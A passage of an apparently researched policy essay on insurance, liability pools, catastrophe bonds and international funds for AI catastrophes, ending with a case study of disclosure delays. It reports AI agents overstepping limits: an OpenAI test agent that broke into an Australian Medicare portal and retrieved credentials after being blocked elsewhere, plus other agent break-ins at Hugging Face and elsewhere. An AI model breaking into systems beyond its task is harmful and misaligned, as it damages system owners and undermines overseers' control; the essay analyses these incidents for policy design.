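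There is almost no direct evidence that pooling compensation leads one state to warn another sooner. The closest evidence is from petrol stations and hospitals within single countries, where a regulator can inspect the site, demand the records and fine people who lie. Between states, the penalty for concealment may be small, and discovery may depend on the wind, as it did when fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden.

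## Proposals for an AI catastrophe fund

As of October 2026, AI developers can buy very little insurance against a catastrophe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Specialist insurers estimate that the biggest developers could be liable for tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer called Testudo, said those developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that much isn't available anywhere.

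Lewin-Smith hopes to sell such cover, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. But Anthropic has also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe, and that the company might be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, the National Law Review reports. However, companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of.

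Most of the AI cover that businesses have is accidental, because their ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurers are now starting to exclude them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 US insurers that have applied to do so. State regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover even if the allegation were false. Others, including AIG, have obtained the option to exclude AI losses but have not used it. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch between businesses' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented market for insuring it.

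Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. If a fault in one model cost 10,000 customers $100,000 each, their insurers would face $1 billion of claims at once. The customers can't recover much of this from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that paid $6,000 could recover at most $6,000 under the contract.

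Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars quoted by CSIS, predicted in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for everyday losses, such as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost when its chatbot invented a refund policy, but less convincing for catastrophes. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and the AI insurance market, which now sells $50 million policies, would have to grow a thousandfold to cover a $50 billion accident.

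### Making other developers pay the excess

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, proposes the simplest pool in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and every other frontier developer would then share the rest of the bill. He borrowed the idea from the state guaranty associations that make US insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

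Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $60 billion of damage. It pays its $20 billion, and four competitors owe the other $40 billion. A formula sets each competitor's share based on its riskiness. If their risk scores were 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion.

Friedman suggests basing the score on a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. A fund could measure these fairly easily, but they mostly reflect the developer's size. A company could double its spending on safeguards without changing its score, or improve its score by training a smaller model, even carelessly. The formula might therefore discourage large models without making developers more careful with them.

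The scores would also have little effect on the start-ups that most need an incentive. A start-up with $200 million gains nothing by reducing its share from $4 billion to $1 billion, because it can't pay either amount. A yearly contribution like the one described earlier would avoid this problem.

Friedman isn't sure that the developer at fault should always have to run out of money first. It might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or its staff and models might end up with a more reckless competitor or a foreign rival. He therefore offers several alternatives:

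- The others could start paying once damages passed a fixed sum. At $5 billion, the developer in the example would pay $5 billion and its competitors $55 billion.
- They could start paying once the developer had lost a set share of what it could afford. At one half, it would pay $10 billion and they would pay $50 billion.
- A public authority could decide case by case.
- Exhaustion could remain the normal rule, with exceptions for unusual cases.

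Under each alternative, the developer saves money exactly when it has caused a disaster. To limit this moral hazard, Friedman would treat the competitors' payments as a loan to the developer and restrict its access to government grants and legal safe harbours. Full repayment would restore most of the developer's incentive to be careful. I worry more that an authority with discretion would create bad incentives than that it would cause delay, since a company could expect gentler treatment if it made itself seem indispensable.

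Friedman argues more broadly that moral hazard already exists, because a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe leaves the victims with the cost. His plan would move that cost to competitors, who could press a developer to stop if they thought it was becoming reckless, and would have more reason to do so. He is right that, with exhaustion as the trigger, the pool doesn't weaken the developer's own incentive to avoid a catastrophe. His hope that competitors would police one another is less certain, since US nuclear operators did so mainly for other reasons.

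Competitors might also prefer that an accident stay hidden. If a company learned that a rival had caused $60 billion of untraced damage, reporting it could cost the company $16 billion.

The plan doesn't change what victims must prove. Competitors pay only after a court has found the first developer liable, and Friedman accepts that the pool will have little effect if courts rarely find developers liable. Where the law requires proof of carelessness, the pool helps fund court judgments rather than paying victims regardless of fault.

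### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

In 2024 Trout proposed changing the liability rule, using US nuclear law as a model. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event involved a weapon of mass destruction or critical infrastructure.

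Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not the companies that adapted or sold its model. Victims would not have to work out whose mistake caused the damage, and insurers would no longer have to cover several companies for the same accident.

Trout would cap developers' liability. He answers the objection that this favors developers by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. If a developer has $20 billion, a $100 billion cap with compulsory insurance makes more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. He also argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

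Trout later estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, so an insurance requirement anywhere near $200 billion would need another source of money. At today's limits for AI, even $1 billion of cover would be hard to find. A law that required cover nobody sells would effectively ban frontier development, unless the developers formed a mutual insurer or the government stepped in.

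Trout also argues that compulsory insurance would influence the companies most likely to build a dangerous model, which are those that most underestimate the danger. Even a founder who thinks a disaster will never happen would have to take the premium into account.

### A government indemnity priced by experts

Private insurers can't cover the worst cases. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover the damage.

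Trout offered his proposal as an alternative to one from Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants courts to award extra damages after an accident that could easily have been much worse. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion, the extra damages might be $1 billion. Trout objects that this would stretch the law, that courts would have to guess the probability, and that developers might spend the money on lawyers. Weil's approach would also make near misses expensive to admit, because a developer that could quietly pay for $10 million of harm would face a bill a hundred times larger once it explained what had nearly happened.

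Trout's scheme would charge the fee before any accident. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey. If the agency put the cost of one disaster at $500 billion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $50 million.

Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for their federal indemnity because they rose only with a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it carefully. His own scheme could have the same flaw, since he recommends a fee that depends on computing power. In his sample survey question, experts are asked how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. He also mentions individual fees, which could reward better safeguards but would require experts to assess each developer separately.

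The survey would include the developers themselves, since they know most about their models. They also have most to gain from lying. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The organisers then pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

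*log (actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)*

For example, experts might have to say whether the chance of a disaster is above or below 1 in 10,000. On average, they predict that 20 per cent will say "above" and 80 per cent "below", but the actual split is 30 to 70. Each expert who said "above" scores log(30/20), or about +0.41, and each who said "below" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

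This rewards honesty because people's private evidence affects what they expect others to think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will usually expect more colleagues to be alarmed than an expert who hasn't seen them would. She therefore expects her honest answer to be more common than the whole group predicts, which makes it her best choice. This holds only if she believes most of the others are answering honestly too.

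A developer has much more money at stake in its fee than in its score. If its answers halved the survey's estimate in the example, it would save $25 million per training run. Trout suggests either paying very large sums for honest answers or leaving a developer's estimates out of the calculation of its own fee. The second option would give the developer a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks and raise their costs. Trout thinks this would usefully hinder developers from colluding to keep fees low, but it would still produce dishonest answers.

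He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent experts. Finding enough of them could be hard, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Even if every expert answers honestly, the survey could be wrong, because the method compares their answers with one another and not with a record of past disasters. It can't correct an error that they all share. Experts also disagree about the risk. In a survey of AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more. A fee based on the higher estimates would be at least five times as high as one based on the median. Trout says the available studies of the method fit the theory but that the method needs more testing.

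Under this proposal, the government would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects several developers support. If three developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $9 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $3 million. A company that posed as three could therefore collect an unearned $6 million, so this formula also needs protection against fraud.

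### Layers of private and public money

The 2026 proposals mostly combine these ideas. In July, Trout and colleagues published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report mainly about ordinary insurance for AI agents. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect private markets to handle catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. For larger catastrophes, they outline four sources of help and leave the details to a later paper.

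One proposal is a mutual, through which frontier AI developers would insure each other. It could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund, and outside insurers could share their expertise. But Trout and colleagues don't expect those insurers to provide most of the money, so most of it would have to come from a handful of members, and a disaster could leave them all short of money at once.

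They would add catastrophe bonds, which raise money from investors, and a special liability regime that could include both strict liability and Friedman's shared excess. A government backstop would cover losses beyond all of these. They argue that governments already provide one, since no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims with nothing. Formally committing to cover these losses would let a government ask for something in return, such as security requirements, more openness or a yearly contribution. The government could also share the results of classified tests that no private insurer could run, for example on whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

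Trout has warned elsewhere that a badly designed backstop creates severe moral hazard. The 37-author paper gives the US terrorism insurance programme, set up after the September 2001 attacks, as a cautionary example. It describes the programme as a straight subsidy and cites evidence that the programme made policyholders less careful.

In a CSIS paper, Gregory Allen proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop that would pay only after developers, their insurers and an industry pool had paid. He would delay it until a national database of AI incidents had enough information to set the amounts. Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. To show why, Allen points to the drugmaker Merck, which spent years in court over whether its insurers could refuse to cover about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack by calling it an act of war.

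Allen recognises that AI fits the nuclear model badly. The United States has about a hundred large reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and each accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in every industry at once, and officials might disagree for months about whether those losses were one event.

He also argues that if the optimists about private insurance are right, the backstop would never be used and cost nothing. But a free backstop can be a subsidy even if it never pays out, as critics say of the nuclear liability ceiling.

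### Where the suggested sizes came from

CSIS puts the design's private first layer at about $500 million and its industry pool in the low tens of billions, and credits both figures to the report by Trout and colleagues. In the text of that report, however, $500 million is the private insurance that each US nuclear site carries, and the low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that private markets in general could bear. The report also contains a diagram of hypothetical layers for AI, with a note that the proportions are only illustrative.

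So neither number is an estimate of what an AI accident would cost or what developers could afford. CSIS says the precise figures matter less than the order in which people pay. That is fair, but a legislator could easily mistake the figures for the result of a calculation. The first figure, $500 million, would also be too small a retention for a rich company. It is about 0.4 per cent of the roughly $131 billion that Anthropic was reported to have on hand this month.

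The two reports are not independent, and some of the people behind them would profit if their advice were followed. Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which audits AI agents and insures them, with better terms for those that do well in the audit (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its early investors included a co-founder of Anthropic. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC and one of the 37, has predicted a $500 billion market, according to Fortune (2025). Others on the list work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, and two work for Anthropic and OpenAI. Being listed as an author commits only Trout to every claim.

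In an article written after he joined AIUC, Trout disclosed the job and said he had finished the research for the article earlier, without the company's money. His two 2024 papers list him as an independent researcher.

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private bodies to check AI systems, sponsored the CSIS report. One of the report's four recommendations is that governments should license such bodies. One of Trout's co-authors is also from Fathom. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, and CSIS discloses the sponsorship, but agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

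### Catastrophe bonds

All these pools depend on somebody being able to pay after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes collecting the money from investors beforehand, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes.

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to meet claims, and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back. Payment to victims wouldn't depend on whether the developer or its competitors had survived.

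The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand a return of 10 to 14 per cent because the risk is uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of bonds. The developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. The proposal suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be small compared with the cost of the catastrophes it describes.

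Each developer would pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, to encourage safety. The index doesn't exist yet. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could replace the work of insurers, because somebody must still assess the developer before investors can price the bonds sensibly.

The choice of trigger affects how quickly victims are paid. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some limit, would release money quickly, but the developer might be the only one able to see it. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but a careless developer would then lose less by causing those losses. The proposal suggests combining the first two, so that a measured event moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether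 to release it. This secures the money early, but victims still have to wait for the court's decision.

Investors could also lose money on the bonds and their technology shares at the same time, since an AI disaster would probably push down the price of those shares. According to the proposal, they could offset this risk by betting against the shares while holding the bonds. This may suit a hedge fund, but it would make the bonds less attractive to a cautious pension fund.

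### Strict liability without a pool

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangers from AI, wants the developers responsible for a catastrophe to pay for it themselves. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make them strictly liable for such harm. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months.

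Under the 12-month rule, many small losses could qualify together. If an agent did $20,000 of damage to each of 50,000 businesses like the dental practice, the losses would total $1 billion, and the practice could claim without proving carelessness, provided that courts treated deleted appointments as property damage. If the agent had damaged only 49,000 businesses, the total would fall short and the practice would have to rely on existing law.

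If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect full compensation from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Unlike Friedman's plan, this wouldn't make an unrelated competitor pay. A developer that published its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

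The bill would also cancel contracts that force other companies to reimburse a frontier developer, so OpenAI couldn't require a small customer to cover damages OpenAI owes. The rule seems meant to stop developers from pressuring weaker companies, and it probably wouldn't prevent a developer from buying insurance or joining a mutual, but lawmakers who want a pool should explicitly say that these are allowed.

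The institute's summary mentions no fund or compulsory insurance, so the bill wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem. People harmed by a start-up could win their case and still receive almost nothing because the company couldn't pay.

### One accident under each proposal

The table compares the proposals using the earlier accident, in which a developer with $20 billion causes $60 billion of damage. It assumes five developers, a $20 billion industry pool that they fund equally, $20 billion of commercial insurance where the law requires it, and the largest initial bond issue. It leaves out anything the developer paid before the accident.

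| Proposal | Who pays | Victims receive | The developer at fault loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, with exhaustion | The developer, then its competitors | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Trout, compulsory insurance | The insurer, then the developer | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Trout, government indemnity | The government | $60 billion | Nothing |
| Layers at the sizes CSIS gives | The developer, the industry pool, then the government | $60 billion, if the government pays $39.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
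| AI Frontiers, bonds | Investors, then the developer | $20.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Future of Life Institute | The developer | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The layered design pays victims in full, but the developer at fault bears less than a quarter of the loss. To make up for this, the design would need a much larger retention or contributions that rise with risk. Friedman's plan looks best in the table only because it assumes that the four competitors could pay $40 billion after a disaster in their own industry. The government indemnity depends entirely on its fee to discourage risk, because a developer that has paid the fee owes no further damages.

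The proposals also differ in what sets off a payment and what the developer has to reveal.

| Proposal | Trigger | How price follows risk | Must victims prove fault? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Damages exceed what the developer can pay | Competitors' shares follow a formula | Depends on existing law | No new duty |
| Trout, compulsory insurance | A Critical AI Occurrence | Insurer sets the premium | No | Insurer monitors the developer |
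| Trout, government indemnity | A disaster the programme covers | Fee follows experts' estimates | No | Developers answer a survey |
| Trout and colleagues | Left open | Insurers and the mutual set prices | No, for some catastrophes | Compulsory reports of severe incidents |
| CSIS | An official certifies a catastrophe | Left open | Left open | Compulsory reports of severe incidents, protected reports of others |
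| AI Frontiers | A court award, measured event or industry total | Surcharge follows a safety index | Depends on the trigger | Published risk data and audits |
| Future of Life Institute | Harm above a set threshold | No price | No | No duty in the summary |

CSIS has the most developed plan for disclosure. Companies could report ordinary incidents to an anonymous national database and get some protection from enforcement in return, as US pilots do when they report near misses. Companies would have to report severe incidents in areas such as healthcare, and Congress could bar the use of the reports in lawsuits. These measures address companies' fear of creating evidence against themselves more directly than a fund can. Trout and colleagues make similar recommendations, and also want governments to change court rules that reward companies for hiding what they learn from an accident.

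As written, none of these proposals makes a developer's share of the bill depend on how quickly it reported the accident. Most could add the rule described earlier, under which a fund recovers its money from a member that hid an accident.

Insurance can also penalise companies whose staff report problems openly. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because staff had reported a safety problem internally, Hindustan Times reports. He meant this to strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. It might persuade directors to fix the problem, but they might equally discourage staff from writing it down.

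### What legislators are considering

Some industry officials have asked the US government for a liability backstop. The bills and laws that CSIS described in August 2026 deal with audits, incident reports and legal protection for developers, and none of them would create a compensation fund.

Illinois passed a law in July that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a bipartisan draft that includes federal incident reporting. It would also make large frontier developers hire a licensed body to check their safety work every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, possibly including the Illinois law.

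Several states are considering making developers harder to sue if they pass an independent check. Connecticut will begin a voluntary trial in July 2027, in which passing the check will count as evidence in the developer's favour. A California bill would offer developers a safe harbour from liability. An Ohio bill would go furthest, by having courts presume that a developer wasn't liable for a particular kind of harm if a licensed body had checked its system for that risk. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, lied to the checkers or hidden a serious risk discovered later.

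Such a law would undercut any pool that pays only after a court finds someone liable. If a checked system caused a $60 billion accident in Ohio through an honest mistake, the developer would probably owe nothing, so the competitors in Friedman's proposal would owe nothing either. A no-fault fund could still pay if its rules required proof of harm and cause but not of the developer's liability.

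## What an international AI fund would have to settle

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. A fund set up under one country's law might not pay for damage like this in another country. Tran expects cross-border harm to become more common, because companies in several countries often build, adapt and use the same model. Covering it would take a treaty, and governments could use the oil and nuclear schemes as a starting point for most of the terms.

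### What counts as an AI accident

An international AI fund would have to settle what counts as an AI incident, and Tran expects governments to disagree about this. Oil can be seen and tested, and radiation can be measured, but public databases already define an AI incident differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. They include Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

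The news sites lost money, and the cause is fairly clear. But every change to search results moves some sites down, so a fund that paid for this would be insuring publishers against bad rankings. Harm that builds up slowly, such as declining trust in the news, is an even worse fit, because nobody can say when it began or how much each person lost. A first treaty could cover deaths, injuries, damaged property and the cost of restoring computers, and leave other kinds of harm to national law.

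The fund would also have to decide which crimes to cover. Tran notes that the nuclear treaties don't excuse an operator when terrorists cause the accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that AI developers should likewise remain responsible for harm that other people do with their systems. That rule makes sense when a thief steals a badly guarded model and uses it to attack a hospital, but less sense when a fraudster asks a public chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. A fund that paid for every crime involving AI would soon be paying for most online fraud, so it might cover only attacks that an AI system itself carried out.

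### Harm that nobody can trace

The oil funds pay for spills from unknown ships because chemical analysis can show that the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund would need similar proof that an agent acting on its own did the damage. This is harder to prove because human hackers exploit the same weaknesses and often use AI tools themselves.

Suppose 1,000 businesses each lose $50,000 in break-ins, 300 of them caused by AI agents acting on their own and the rest by humans. The fund's investigators recognise nine in ten of the agent break-ins but mistake one in five human break-ins for the work of an agent. The fund would then pay 270 valid claims and 140 invalid ones, and 34 per cent of the $20.5 million it paid out would go to businesses that didn't qualify.

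The fund could instead pay all 1,000 businesses 30 per cent of their losses. Developers would pay the correct total of $15 million, but 70 per cent of it would go to businesses that no agent had harmed, and the real victims would get only $15,000 each.

Either rule would also attract fraud. A business that lost money to an ordinary criminal could blame an agent, or a business could use one to attack its own computers. The fund could discourage this by making claimants bear the first part of each loss, report the break-in to the police and hand over their records.

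Developers' records may be more useful. OpenAI found the Australian breach by going back through billions of training and test runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. So a developer may be able to trace a break-in that looks untraceable to the victim. The fund could send every member the time of an attack and the address of the computer attacked, and require each to search its logs.

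Paying for untraceable harm would give members a reason to keep poor logs, because the pool would cover any accident that nobody could trace. To prevent that, the fund could charge most of the cost of untraced attacks to members whose records can't rule them out. With that rule, such payments could probably work for agents running on members' own computers. For models that anyone can copy and run, the fund would have to accept more mistaken payments or reject more real victims.

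### Three ways to divide the levy

Contributions could depend on the computing power a developer uses, its revenue, or how much its customers use its models. The choice makes a large difference. Here three invented developers share a levy of $100 million:

| Developer | By computing power | By revenue | By customer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests large models but sells little | $50 million | $10 million | $10 million |
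| Sells its models to many businesses | $30 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| Publishes its models for anyone to copy | $20 million | $10 million | $40 million |

A levy could be based on revenue, which auditors already check, or on customer use, which resembles the tonnage on which oil companies pay. But the model that broke into the Australian website was an internal experiment with no customers, so only a levy on computing power would have charged for it.

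The European Union's AI Act already uses computing power in a similar way. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Such a threshold needs regular revision, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. It also doesn't reflect how careful a developer is, so the fund would still need a retention or a surcharge for poor safety.

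Customers could pay the levy instead, as oil receivers do. There are far more customers than developers, so each would pay much less. But customers usually can't inspect a model or make it safer, and Tran notes that many companies building on these models, particularly in poorer countries, are too small to absorb large losses. A minimum like the oil funds' 150,000 tonnes could exempt these small companies. Developers should pay the retention in any case, since they decide how to train, test and guard a model. They would probably pass some of their levy on to customers through higher prices.

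### Open models, government systems and countries that stay out

Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a model published by an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is liable too. A fund could pay injured patients without waiting for an answer.

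Charging for models that anyone can download is difficult because nobody can count the copies. The fund could charge the developer a single fee for publishing the model, based on the computing power used to train it. Cloud companies that run the model for customers could pay according to use. People who run it on their own machines would pay nothing, and the other contributors would cover any damage they did.

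An AI fund that excluded state systems, as the oil funds exclude warships, would not cover military systems, which could cause some of the worst accidents. But governments are unlikely to let an international fund inspect their weapons or read their intelligence agencies' logs. A treaty could instead make each government pay for the harm its own systems do abroad, though the government would first have to admit that the system was its own.

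Some important countries would probably not join an international AI fund. China belongs to neither of the two main nuclear liability conventions, Paris and Vienna. The two conventions also operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a Paris country didn't automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna country. Tran reports that governments argued over whether careful countries should pay for mismanagement elsewhere. That dispute would be sharper for an AI fund, because a few countries have most of the leading developers, while the victims could be anywhere.

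A levy on use would let member states set up a fund without the countries where AI developers are based. The oil funds bill the company that receives a cargo, regardless of where the tanker is registered. Members could similarly tax AI services sold on their territory, wherever the developer is based. If their citizens and businesses bought $200 billion of these services a year, a 1 per cent levy would raise $2 billion. The fund could then pay victims, but without help from the developer's home government it would struggle to inspect the developer or obtain its logs.

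### Five payers instead of 95

If five developers split a $20 billion bill equally, each owes $4 billion, or 20 per cent. A US reactor's share of the $5 billion accident described earlier was about 1 per cent, so the developers would have much more reason to watch one another.

Suppose a rival has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $20 billion bill, and an inspection would cut that chance by a tenth. The inspection would save the pool an average of $20 million a year. In a pool of five, each member would save $4 million, so one developer could pay the full cost of a $3 million inspection and still come out ahead. In a pool of 95, each would save about $210,000, so no member would pay for the inspection alone. The treaty would still have to require the rival to admit its competitors' inspectors.

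A small pool is also fragile. If the developer at fault goes bankrupt, the other four owe $5 billion each. If the disaster also bankrupts a second developer, the remaining three owe about $6.7 billion each.

Several accidents could also happen at the same time. Suppose each of the five developers has a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion accident each year. If the accidents are unrelated, two or more will fall in the same year about once in 1,000 years. But if half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that all five share, all of them will have an accident together about once in 200 years, and the bill will be $100 billion. Shared weaknesses are plausible, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems.

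The fund should collect some money in advance and keep it out of technology shares, because a disaster could also scare investors away from all five developers just as their retrospective premiums came due. If each developer paid $400 million a year, the fund would have $20 billion after ten years, ignoring interest. If a disaster happened at the end of the third year, the fund would have only $6 billion.

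By international standards, $20 billion is a large sum. On Tran's figures, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability and a treaty that supplements it provide at least €1.5 billion, with €700 million or more from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. But one faulty model could do damage in far more countries than a tanker or a reactor could. Split among 100 countries, $20 billion averages $200 million each, and the fund might have to pay early claimants only a fraction of their losses until all the claims were in.

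Each country could set its own limit, as the Vienna Convention allows. More countries might then join, but victims in poorer countries would probably be entitled to less.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian break-in is a useful test of whether a fund would speed up disclosure. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another agency's site, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates come from documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

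| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, sees the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

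OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the break-in, and at least another 29 days to tell Australia.

The prospect of paying damages probably doesn't explain the 29 days. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". If the investigation and repairs had cost Australia $5 million, that would have been no more than OpenAI later spent on ten days of searching its own records. A pool that covered nine-tenths of such a small bill would hardly have changed what OpenAI stood to lose by speaking up.

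Other consequences were potentially more serious. The government considered whether the break-in was a crime, and OpenAI was already facing bad publicity over Hugging Face. Nothing published shows that such worries caused this delay, though they could make any company hesitate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI, writing about another incident, said the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour.

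OpenAI eventually reported the breach, although no fund existed to encourage reporting. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it if the company had not come forward. By early October the company was monitoring training in real time, and it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The compensation rules had not changed in the meantime, so better monitoring and public criticism more likely explain the faster notice.

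### How often companies report their own incidents

Companies rarely report AI incidents in their financial filings. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 incidents in their databases to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The companies reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in their filings.

Companies did not necessarily hide the other 98 per cent. The databases rely on press coverage, so most of these incidents were already public, and a company has to disclose only the risks that matter to its investors. The study also leaves out private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and warnings given privately. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

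In 67 per cent of the cases where an AI system failed or someone attacked it, companies mentioned that kind of risk in their filings before or soon after the incident. They did so in only 2 per cent of cases of harm to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mostly disclose harm that could cost them money. If so, a fund that paid for the harm could give companies less reason to mention it to investors, unless the fund's rules separately required them to report it.

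### Terms for prompt notice

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One asks officials to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation sets no rule or start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

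An international fund could also apply the rule described earlier and recover what it pays victims from any member that didn't notify the affected state and the system's owner within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a breach. Under that limit, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did.

Because the damage in such cases may be tiny, losing the fund's help is a weak penalty. A fixed charge for each day of delay would be a stronger one. At $1 million a day, those 26 days would have cost $26 million.

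Early notices will contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. It later said publicly that the model had retrieved some, in an account reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The fund should let members correct honest errors without losing its help, or they will wait until they are certain before giving notice.

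The fund must also require members to look for incidents. If the 72 hours start only when a developer suspects something, the developer gains by never checking its logs. OpenAI went back through its earlier runs only after the Hugging Face break-in. The fund could require members to search recent runs every week and to keep the records for several years.

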